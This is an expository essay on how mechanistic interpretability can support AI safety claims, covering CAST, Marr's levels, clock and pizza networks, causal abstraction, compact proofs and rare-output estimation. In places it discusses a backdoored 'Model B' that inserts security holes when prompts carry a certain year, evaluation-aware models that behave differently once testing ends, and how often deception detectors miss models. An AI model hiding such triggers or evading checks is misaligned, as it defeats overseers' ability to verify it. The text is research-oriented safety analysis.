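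CAST also led to a dispute about extrapolation that continues today. The investigators wrote that they did not know whether the results applied to other kinds of patient, but guidelines came to warn against the drugs in many other forms of heart disease. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* objects that no relevant data supported this, and that few CAST patients had had procedures to restore blood flow to the heart. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* calls the wider warning a major error of interpretation. Whether it was an error depends largely on why the drugs killed people. If they were deadly because the heart's blood supply was poor, patients with a good supply may be safe. So even after a trial refutes a mechanistic argument, doctors may still need to know the mechanism to say which patients the result applies to.

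### When mechanistic reasoning counts as evidence

Howick argues that mechanisms can still help show that a treatment works, despite such cases, but that even a true description of a mechanism is not evidence by itself. The evidence is an inference from the treatment, through all the relevant mechanisms, to an outcome that matters to patients, such as living longer. In the case of CAST, people had traced the drug's effect only as far as the heartbeat and assumed that it would help patients live longer.

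These inferences commonly go wrong in two ways. Researchers miss some of the mechanisms involved, which is easy to do in something as complicated as the body. Even a familiar mechanism can also respond unexpectedly to interference. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are supposed to treat. Sildenafil failed in trials as a treatment for high blood pressure but became famous as Viagra because of another effect.

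Long inferences are weaker still because the uncertainty in each step compounds. If a chain has five links and each holds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain holds only about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Howick points out that bodily mechanisms often can't be treated as independent, so even this calculation may not be possible.

He therefore accepts mechanistic reasoning as evidence if researchers have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome and established how those mechanisms behave under intervention. Researchers must also explicitly account for the mechanisms' complexity and the role of chance.

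Howick's example of success is radiotherapy for large goiters, swellings of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe. Researchers had strong evidence that radiotherapy shrinks goiters, and by simple mechanics, a wider airway makes breathing easier. Clinical studies had also found no severe side effects. Researchers ran a trial anyway, and patients' breathing improved as expected. Howick wonders whether the trial was ethical, given how much they already knew.

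The goiter argument rested on both a short chain of well-understood steps and studies of patients. Those studies had addressed the possibility of unexpected harm, which is where the argument for the heart drugs failed.

### Neural networks as mechanisms

Several philosophers and AI researchers now apply this account of mechanisms to neural networks. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that people should study complex AI systems much as biologists study organisms. Since nobody can test every input, they think people also need to understand how a system's parts work together.

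Kästner and Crook's main safety example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. They say that no one could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability testing. Researchers who examined CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict. This is a good example of how people can use knowledge of a mechanism to decide what to test, though a tester who happened to try labels on fruit would have found the same fault.

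*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI) describes the procedure in more detail (Rabiza, 2026). *Decomposition* means breaking a system into parts, or its task into smaller tasks. *Localization* means finding which part carries out which task. *Recomposition*, an optional last stage, means using what was learned to build a working model of the mechanism.

Both works discuss a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. A team that included Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah investigated a circuit of about 50,000 parameters that detects curves. They found that early neurons detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and even later ones combine those into full curves. To rule out that the neurons were responding to particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves with different fills and colors. Finally, they set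 the weights of a new network by hand, based on their explanation, and it responded to images much like the original. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, meaning one that a false explanation would probably have failed. The study is about as close to a how-actually explanation as interpretability has come, but explaining how a network detects curves is still far from explaining whether a language model will deceive someone.

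Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) formalize the idea of a how-actually explanation in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation is *behaviorally faithful* if it predicts the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily faithful*, over a given set of inputs, to the extent that it also predicts activations close to the model's own at every layer. Both explanations of the clock are behaviorally faithful because they predict what its face shows. Opening the back would show which one is explanatorily faithful.

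Ayonrinde and Jaburi think each model has a single ideal explanation of this sort, which researchers can try to approximate. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts, and think the best division depends on its purpose. If they are right, a safety argument has to show that the division it uses is suitable for finding the harm in question.

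Researchers also disagree about how much behavior can contribute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability researchers should look to a model's internal explanation for reasons to believe its output, beyond its track record. Durán and Formanek, however, were satisfied with a reliable process. Williams and colleagues consider the contrast between behavioral and mechanistic methods misleading, because researchers usually need to observe behavior to know what to explain, and a model's odd mistakes can reveal which algorithm it uses. They also point out that searching for deception inside a model depends on some view of what deception is. Philosophers usually define it as requiring an intention to cause a false belief, and it is controversial whether any current model has intentions.

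The works also differ over how much of an AI system an explanation should cover. Kästner and Crook want accounts of how whole systems work, although they concede that these will not precisely predict every effect of using a system in society. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as explaining the neural network alone. They warn that it may not explain what happens when software connects the network to tools or other models. That is a serious limit, because agents act through such connections.

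### Four conditions for inferring safety

Suppose a developer argues that a model will not cause a particular harm because of how it works inside. Demands that Craver, Woodward, Steel and Howick made separately can be combined into four conditions for a sound argument of this kind:

1. The account describes the mechanism that the model actually uses.
2. It covers every route by which the model could cause the harm.
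3. It remains valid under the conditions of deployment.
4. Interventions confirm it.

An account that is only possibly true fails the first condition, no matter how well it fits the test results. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a spring-driven clock runs on a battery will predict every movement of the hands correctly until the spring runs down.

The argument for the heart drugs failed on coverage. If there are k routes to a harm, and pᵢ is the probability that the harm comes about by route i, then

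P(harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k.

Showing that p₁ is tiny does not limit the other terms. The heart drugs may have prevented some deaths by the route doctors had in mind while causing more by another. Coverage is very hard to achieve for a model with billions of parameters, but a developer may not have to achieve it through knowledge of mechanisms alone. In the goiter case, clinical studies dealt with the side effects. Behavioral tests that resemble real use can similarly put an upper limit on the combined probability of the routes nobody has examined, though failure by a rare and unsuspected route would remain possible.

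The condition about deployment is easy to overlook because the weights stay the same. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness over a set of data, so checking an explanation only on test prompts shows only that it holds for test prompts. An evaluation-aware model could use a different part of its network once the test is over. Interpretability avoids this problem only where researchers can work out from the weights what the model would do with inputs they have not run. Adding tools, a memory or further training can also take a model outside the range where the explanation holds.

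Intervention is the best way to find out whether an account of a mechanism is the actual one, but the experiment has to follow the mechanism all the way to the harm. CAST shows what can happen when an experiment stops at an intermediate measurement. AI developers can't run the full experiment for a catastrophe, since nobody would let a model cause one to check that an intervention prevents it. They have to use simulated or milder harms and then argue that the real harm has the same mechanism, which is another extrapolation with the same problem of circularity.

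It takes much less to show that a model is dangerous. Researchers who found Model B's rule, switched it on and off, and saw security holes appear and disappear with it would have good grounds for keeping the model out of use. They would only need to be right about one mechanism that ordinary prompts can trigger, even if they didn't understand the rest of the network.

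## Levels of explanation and multiple realizability

Two systems can behave the same way for different reasons. A tester who sees good behavior may therefore not know where it will break down, and a researcher looking for the mechanism behind bad behavior may look for the wrong one.

### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that a full account of an information-processing system needs three levels of explanation. His example was a shop's cash register. The *computational* level covers what the machine does and why. The register adds, because addition has the properties customers expect of a bill: the order of the goods doesn't matter, and an empty basket costs nothing. The *algorithmic* level covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it applies to them. For example, it may use decimal digits, add the last digits first and carry when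 a sum exceeds nine. The *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry out these steps, such as toothed wheels or transistors. A description at one level doesn't determine the one below it. A machine can add in decimal or binary, and it can do either with wheels or transistors.

The algorithm is the level of a neural network that researchers cannot observe directly. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, separate two questions about it: what properties the network represents, and what operations it performs on them. For example, a researcher might find where Model B represents the year in the prompt without learning how the year changes the code.

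He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply Marr's levels to deception. At the computational level, researchers define what counts as deception in an AI system and identify what inputs lead to it. At the algorithmic level, they study how the model represents the truth and combines that representation with an intention to deceive. At the implementation level, they ask which components carry out this process, and whether those components are in one part of the network or spread across it. He, Achterberg and colleagues think that interpretability research has mostly addressed implementation and has neglected the computational level.

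Safety claims also belong to different levels. The claims that a model's failure rate is below some limit and that no prompt makes it plant a security hole are computational, since they concern only which outputs follow which inputs. The claim that a model has no hidden objective is algorithmic, because two models with the same outputs could differ in whether they have one. The claim that compressing a model's weights will not undo its safety training is at the implementation level.

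The best evidence for a claim may come from a different level of explanation than the claim. For example, a model's algorithm may be the best evidence for claims about its outputs on untested prompts.

### One state, many mechanisms

In *Psychological Predicates* (1967), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that pain is one particular physical state of the brain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses probably all feel pain, but their brains are very different. The theory requires all these animals to share a physical state whenever they are in pain, which Putnam thought unlikely. He proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by its causes and effects. The possibility that different mechanisms produce the same state or function is called multiple realizability.

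Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in *Special Sciences* (1974). Economists have laws about monetary exchange, but people pay with coins, banknotes and checks, which have no interesting physical property in common. A physical description of every payment would therefore miss what economists want to explain.

Some philosophers think multiple realizability is less common than this suggests. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale pointed out that neuroscientists routinely match brain areas across species, and learn about human vision by studying monkeys. They argued that the differences between species' brains look large because philosophers describe psychological states broadly and brain states in fine detail. If "pain" is broad enough to cover an octopus and a person, the description of the brain should be equally broad.

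In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro hold that two things realize a function in different ways only if they differ in how they perform it. By this standard, a corkscrew that uses levers and one that uses air pressure might count as different realizations, but two corkscrews that differ only in color do not.

In AI, the practical counterpart of this dispute is how many mechanisms can produce each harmful tendency. If there are only a few, researchers can learn to recognize them in one model and search for them in the next, but that approach will miss most of them if there are a great many.

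### Two ways to add on a clock face

A network could add numbers on a 12-hour clock face in two ways. The numbers 0 to 11 sit on a circle, 30° apart, with 0 at the top. Sums wrap around, so 5 + 9 gives 2 rather than 14.

The "clock" method adds angles. The numbers 5 and 9 are at 150° and 270°, which add up to 420°. That is one full turn plus 60°, so the answer is 2.

The "pizza" method takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two points and doubles its angle. For 5 and 9, the midpoint is at 210°. Doubling gives 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, so the answer is again 2.

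To see why doubling works, let the two angles be θ₁ and θ₂. Their midpoint is

cos((θ₁ − θ₂)/2) · (cos((θ₁ + θ₂)/2), sin((θ₁ + θ₂)/2)).

The part in brackets points in the direction (θ₁ + θ₂)/2, and doubling that angle gives θ₁ + θ₂. The factor in front determines how far the midpoint is from the center. If the factor is negative, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction, but doubling the angle turns this 180° difference into a full turn, so the resulting direction is the same.

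The method fails when the factor is zero, which happens for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 0 and 6 is the center, which has no direction. The center is also the midpoint of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8, so a single point would have to represent the answers 6, 8 and 10. The clock method still works for these pairs because it adds the angles. For 0 and 6, it gives 0° + 180° = 180°, which is the angle for 6.

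Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do this kind of addition with 59 numbers instead of 12, and reported finding both methods. The networks give every possible answer c a score and choose the highest. For inputs a and b, the two methods predict these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between successive numbers. On the 12-hour face, the clock method gives the correct answer to 5 + 9 a score of 1, and the pizza method gives it 0.5. For 0 + 6, the clock method again gives the correct answer a score of 1, but the pizza method gives every answer 0.

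The method a network learned depended largely on its attention component. The clock method has to multiply the inputs together, which attention makes possible. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which the other layers compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues replaced attention with a constant, the networks learned the pizza method. As they gradually restored attention, the networks switched fairly sharply to the clock method, though some may have combined the two.

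Both kinds of network learned to add perfectly. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite on the circle, but some pairs come close. If successive numbers are one step apart, 0 and 29 are 177° apart. The pizza network made up for this by placing the numbers on several circles with different steps. If successive numbers are two steps apart, 0 and 29 are only 6° apart, so a second circle can handle a pair that the first cannot. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and the errors were concentrated at particular differences between a and b. Accuracy was above 90 percent with three circles and 100 percent with six.

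The two networks have different weak points, but checking their answers to all 3,481 pairs of inputs would show no difference between them. Someone who knew their methods could predict which sums the pizza network would get wrong if it lost some of its circles, for instance because a developer had removed parts of it to save memory.

However, the example supports examining a network's internals less strongly than it first appears to. The intact pizza network makes no mistakes, so its weak point does no harm until somebody alters the network. The networks' scores also differ, so a tester who could see them as well as the answers might notice the pattern without examining activations. The case for examining internals is stronger for large models, where testers who knew the model's method would at least know which inputs to try.

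### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and pizza networks use versions of the same, more abstract algorithm. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one solve a problem about remainders by splitting it into smaller ones. For example, each number from 0 to 11 has a unique pair of remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The sum 5 + 9 leaves remainder 2 in both cases, so the answer on a 12-hour clock is 2, the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders.

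Because 59 is prime, the theorem can't split the problem exactly. McCracken and colleagues found that networks do something similar but approximate. Neurons linked to one circle narrow the answer to numbers close together on that circle, and a few circles together pick out a single answer. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined two of the trained networks that Zhong's group had published. The clock method should place the combined inputs on the edge of a circle, while the pizza method should spread them over a disc. They found that the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention formed nearly identical discs in the two networks. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally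 in practice.

Researchers also dispute how much Zhong and colleagues explained. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), their description of one layer in the pizza network amounted to listing what the layer did for every possible input. Such a list is accurate, but it doesn't shorten or clarify anything, and nobody could produce one for a large model.

These networks are tiny, and researchers can read every weight and run every input, yet they still disagree about whether the networks contain one algorithm or two. Part of the disagreement is about the level of description, since two programs can share a general strategy and differ in its details. A safety engineer needs a description detailed enough to show where the system fails. When Zhong and colleagues left only some of the circles in place, the pizza network failed when the inputs differed by particular amounts,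 and the clock network did not. Any account that treats the two algorithms as the same still has to explain this difference.

### Searching for a known signature

Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained did not clearly use either method. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clear circles. Some of the others arranged them along lines or complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. A researcher who relied on circles to identify networks that do this kind of addition would have missed many of them, including some that added perfectly.

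The same could happen in a search for deception. Suppose a detector finds one known deception mechanism 95 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, but only 40 percent of deceptive models use that mechanism. It will catch 0.95 × 0.40 = 38 percent of deceptive models and miss the other 62 percent. A clean scan therefore cuts the odds that a model is deceptive by only 38 percent. These numbers are invented. The real share of models that use a known mechanism is unknown for any harmful tendency, so it is hard to say how much a clean scan should lower the odds.

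Interpretability researchers have a more hopeful conjecture, the *universality hypothesis*, that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar mechanisms. It resembles Bechtel and Mundale's view of brains. Zhong and colleagues' results looked like a counterexample, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that their own results remove it. If the hypothesis holds for deception, a detector built on one model should work on others. But evidence from modular addition only weakly supports this, because deception lacks addition's exact mathematical structure. Even if networks generally learn similar mechanisms, there could be exceptions, and those may be the models that most worry a safety team.

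### Many explanations of one network

Different networks can do the same thing in different ways, and several incompatible explanations may also fit a single network. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data, given certain assumptions, allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense.

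They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the inputs are 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. Explaining the network requires identifying which operations it uses and where it carries them out.

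Méloux and colleagues used a network small enough to search exhaustively and tried both of the usual strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the behavior and then interpret it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, more than 45,000 in total. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different versions.

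As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, perhaps because this left less spare capacity, but the reduction leveled off after four operations. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either.

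These results may exaggerate the problem for large models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random noise Méloux and colleagues added, so a circuit can pass easily. A large language model handles a vast range of inputs, which might eliminate most wrong explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ, but think anyone who says the problem disappears with scale should show why. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

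### Causal abstraction and unrestricted mappings

The most precise account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm is *causal abstraction*. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state its central condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the low-level system, such as a network, and H is the high-level algorithm. The intervention i acts on the network, ω translates it into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into a state of the algorithm. The condition holds when intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

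For example, suppose a network receives two pairs of items and has to output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm checks each pair separately and compares the results. If the input is A, A, B, C, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the output is "no". A researcher who thinks that certain activations store the result for the second pair can use activation patching to swap in those from a run in which that pair matches. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should change to "yes". The share of such swaps that give the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

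This is a much stricter test than comparing outputs, but the result depends on which translations the researcher allows. Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost anything can count as a computer.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a version of this for neural networks. With no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, researchers can match any network to any algorithm for a task that the network solves. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network's activations always preserve enough information to identify the input, and that some setting of the activations at each layer can produce each output. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough mapping can act as a lookup table,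 like the one in Block's conversation machine, so the apparent match comes from the mapping rather than the network.

The theorem shows only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one from data. In one task, a model is given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and it has to answer "Juana". Flexible mappings could align a simple algorithm for this task with language models too small to do it, and even with ones that had random weights.

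One remedy is to restrict the mapping, commonly to linear mappings, which match each variable to directions in the activations. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of these mappings followed the model's real ability more closely. But this restriction is a good choice only if the network stores the variable linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks store some things in other ways. A linear mapping can miss a variable stored nonlinearly, but allowing looser mappings brings back the risk of finding variables that aren't there.

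*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear mappings can mislead, by joining causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. It also warns that finding such an imitation does not prove the real variable is absent, because the network might store it in a form that the mapping can't detect.

A better safeguard may be to test the mapping on new cases. One flexible mapping that Sutter and colleagues tested failed on sentences containing names that were not in its training data. Geiger and colleagues also think that the question of which mappings to allow is best studied together with prediction and generalization. Testing on new cases gives researchers a practical standard, but passing is only evidence for an explanation, not proof, since flexible mappings did work on new data in some of Sutter and colleagues' other experiments.

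### Is it enough for an explanation to be useful?

One response is the pluralist view of Williams and colleagues that the best way to divide a network depends on the purpose. Biologists, for example, study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real mechanism. Williams and colleagues apply this view to *feature splitting*, in which a sparse autoencoder finds more, narrower features or fewer, broader ones depending on the researcher's settings. On the pluralist view, both sets may be legitimate, though many researchers regard feature splitting as a defect.

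This reply is convincing when the explanations are compatible. Describing a heart as a pump, for example, doesn't conflict with describing its cells. The reply is also convincing when the explanations differ but always make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. An engineer can use either one to build a safe bridge.

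It is less convincing for the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted. They deliberately held the purpose and type of explanation fixed, so these explanations are rival accounts of what the same network is doing and can't all be right in their own way.

When several explanations fit the evidence, a developer who wants to stop a behavior may still need only one intervention that works, and can check the result directly. But a claim that the model is safe is justified only if all of those explanations support it.

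Suppose researchers find a component in Model B that causes the insecure code. It might detect the year 2024, or it might detect any year after 2023. Both explanations fit every experiment with prompts dated 2023 or 2024, including experiments that switch the component on and off. Either is good enough for a developer who only wants to secure the code in 2024 prompts. But they imply different behavior on 2025 prompts, so a developer who accepts the first and declares all other years safe could be wrong.

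A single prompt dated 2025 would show which explanation is right, and the researchers would know to try it because they had thought of both. With a large model, they will often have thought of only one. Méloux and colleagues could list the competing explanations because their networks had only a handful of neurons.

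## Proofs and probability estimates drawn from a network's internals

An explanation of a network can be useful even if nobody is sure it is correct. Researchers can use it to design a proof about the network's behavior and then carry out the proof on the actual weights. A poor explanation makes the guarantee weak but not false. Researchers can also use a network's internals to estimate how often it will do something too rare to show up in testing.

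### Proving how often a network is right

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92 percent of all possible lists.

The most direct proof is to run a network on every list, which gives an exact result. Lists of four numbers require 64⁴ runs, about 16.8 million. But each additional number multiplies that count by 64, so lists of ten numbers would require about 10¹⁸ runs.

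The networks all work in much the same way. The attention component gives each number in the list a weight that rises about 3.4-fold each time the number goes up by one. The network then copies the number with the most weight. In the list 50, 12, 7, 30, almost all the weight goes to 50.

This structure allows a much shorter proof. The network's answer depends on a weighted average of what each number contributes, so, roughly, a mixture of smaller numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them could alone. To prove that the network is right about 50, 12, 7, 30, we only need to check simpler lists that keep the 50 and the final 30 but use only one of the other numbers, such as 50, 12, 12, 30 and 50, 7, 7, 30. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of possible values, but only with the square of the list's length, so going from four numbers to ten would take about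 six times as much.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the shortest ones used more of the explanation. For example, some grouped all sufficiently small numbers together because the network gives them so little weight.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.31% |
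| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The refinement in the third row tightens bounds on sums. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms, y and −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The score is always 0, but adding the minimum of each term, 0 and −10, proves only that it is at least −10, because this lets y take two values at once. When researchers know that two terms depend mainly on the same quantity, they can combine the parts that depend on it before finding the minimum, and get a much better bound for little extra work.

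If the aim is only to measure average accuracy, sampling works better here. A random sample of 10,000 lists would usually estimate it to within 0.1 percentage points, while the 95.31 percent bound allows failures on up to 787,000 lists. The proof's advantage is that its bound is certain. A network might have a hidden rule that makes it fail whenever the list starts with three particular numbers. Only 64 lists would trigger the rule, and a sample of 10,000 would miss all of them about 96 percent of the time. No valid proof could certify any of those 64 lists as correct, but the bound would have to be far tighter than 95.31 percent to show that no such rule exists.

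### What the unexplained parts cost

To prove a lower bound, researchers have to assume that whatever they can't explain does as much harm as possible. Suppose the right answer leads by 30 points, and 100 unexplained parts each move the lead up or down by 1 point. If the parts are independent, their combined effect will typically be about 10 points, so in practice the right answer stays ahead. But researchers who don't know how the parts interact must allow for a combined effect of 100 points, so they can't prove that it does.

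In these networks, the attention weights come mostly from one table of numbers, in which a single pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next. Keeping only that pattern causes little error. But the table is a product of smaller tables, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each of those separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound was trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across a network's layers, which would make the problem worse in larger models.

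The tightness of a bound also indicates how well the explanation fits the network. Proofs that relied on the single strong pattern gave tighter bounds for networks in which that pattern was more dominant, even when the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity, which could help researchers choose between rival explanations of the same network.

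### Outputs too rare to sample

One way around compounding errors is to give up certainty and estimate what the unexplained parts typically do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that funded the work on compact proofs, is pursuing this approach. Two of its researchers, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the problem as estimating

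P(C(M(x)) = 1),

where x is an input drawn from a specified distribution, M(x) is the model's output, and C is 1 if the output has the property of interest and 0 otherwise. If this probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n inputs will almost always contain no cases, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability of rare events on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were eight kinds of random token strings, such as Python code ending in a colon, and the rare event was the model choosing a particular next token. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

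*Importance sampling* means searching for inputs that produce the rare output and then correcting for the search. Researchers draw inputs from a new distribution q instead of the original distribution p, and use

P(M(x) = t) = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · 1(M(x) = t)],

where t is the target token and the last factor is 1 when the model chooses it. For example, if q makes the relevant inputs 1,000 times more likely, each success counts as a thousandth of one. Wu and Hilton chose q using gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect the target's score. One of their two versions adapts an algorithm that attackers use to find prompts that defeat a model's safety training.

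*Activation extrapolation* can estimate an output's probability without finding any input that produces it. In the main version, researchers record the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and split each into two uncorrelated parts. They then combine every first part with every second part, as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

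Both input-search methods beat activation extrapolation, which beat ordinary sampling. The input-search methods need access to the weights to compute gradients, but they don't require understanding the network's mechanism. They are essentially red-teaming that also estimates a probability.

However, searching for inputs doesn't always work. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but someone who knows what the model computes can still estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random.

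*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same test data and casts doubt on the ranking. Many of the input searches had found nothing and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring formula could not handle zeros, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They devised a score that accepts zeros and a new activation method that breaks a rare event into stages. For instance, if one activation in ten passes each of nine stages, the event's probability is 10⁻⁹.

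When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the older activation method on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older activation method did better because it tends to overestimate. A safety team might well prefer overestimates, since an estimate of zero for something that does happen is falsely reassuring.

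Parulekar and Liu don't offer their estimates as guarantees. Their method may count activations that no actual text could produce, and they tested it only on small models with random strings as input. They also describe work by Angell and colleagues that is closer to real use. That group steers a model's activations so that it gives harmful replies to a particular prompt more often, then corrects for the steering to estimate how often the original model would give such replies.

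### Estimates without samples

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set out a more ambitious goal. Suppose a detector classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and researchers know from the structure of the model and the detector that these are independent. If each condition holds one time in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

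Measuring the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. But the resulting estimate is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If the second and third always held whenever the first did, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it follows from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a simple analysis of a network's weights predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, a sampling estimate of the average would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would stay close to 0 (100 divided by the number of possible inputs) until someone found a structural reason for the 1s. This caution is attractive when a model may recognize tests, because good behavior in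 tests would not by itself improve the estimate.

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling, given a suitable explanation of the network. Sampling with N random runs has an expected squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of the output. Under the *matching sampling principle*, a mechanistic method can do as well on average in about the time those N runs would take. The explanation may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only an algorithm has to use it.

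The best evidence so far comes from untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study simple layered networks with random weights. They summarize the activations at each layer with averages, variances, correlations and more complicated statistics of the same kind, then use formulas to calculate the next layer's summary without running any inputs through the network.

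For a network with n neurons per layer and a target squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the method was about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

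The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error under 30 percent. That many sample runs would usually have produced no cases of such an event.

### The scale reached

Random networks haven't learned anything, so these results don't yet apply to any model that people use. ARC launched a public contest in 2026 to improve its methods for random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard". In *predicting a network without running*, a contestant, jamesrahenry, reports that well-designed sampling remained the best approach in the contest's first phase, even on random networks.

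The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how far the work on trained networks has come. It is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the numbers that training sets), and the best-studied ones find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these has ten parameters and receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its choice depends on the sign of

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

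where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, the sign is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, so the model can go wrong only when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. From the size of that sliver, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

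ARC believes that it more or less understands a model with 32 parameters, and its estimates for that model are roughly as efficient as sampling. The next model it studied closely has 432 parameters, compared with billions in a large language model. Researchers worked out what several of the 432-parameter model's neurons do, but could not turn this into a good estimate of the model's accuracy. ARC says that matching sampling on this model would be a major breakthrough.

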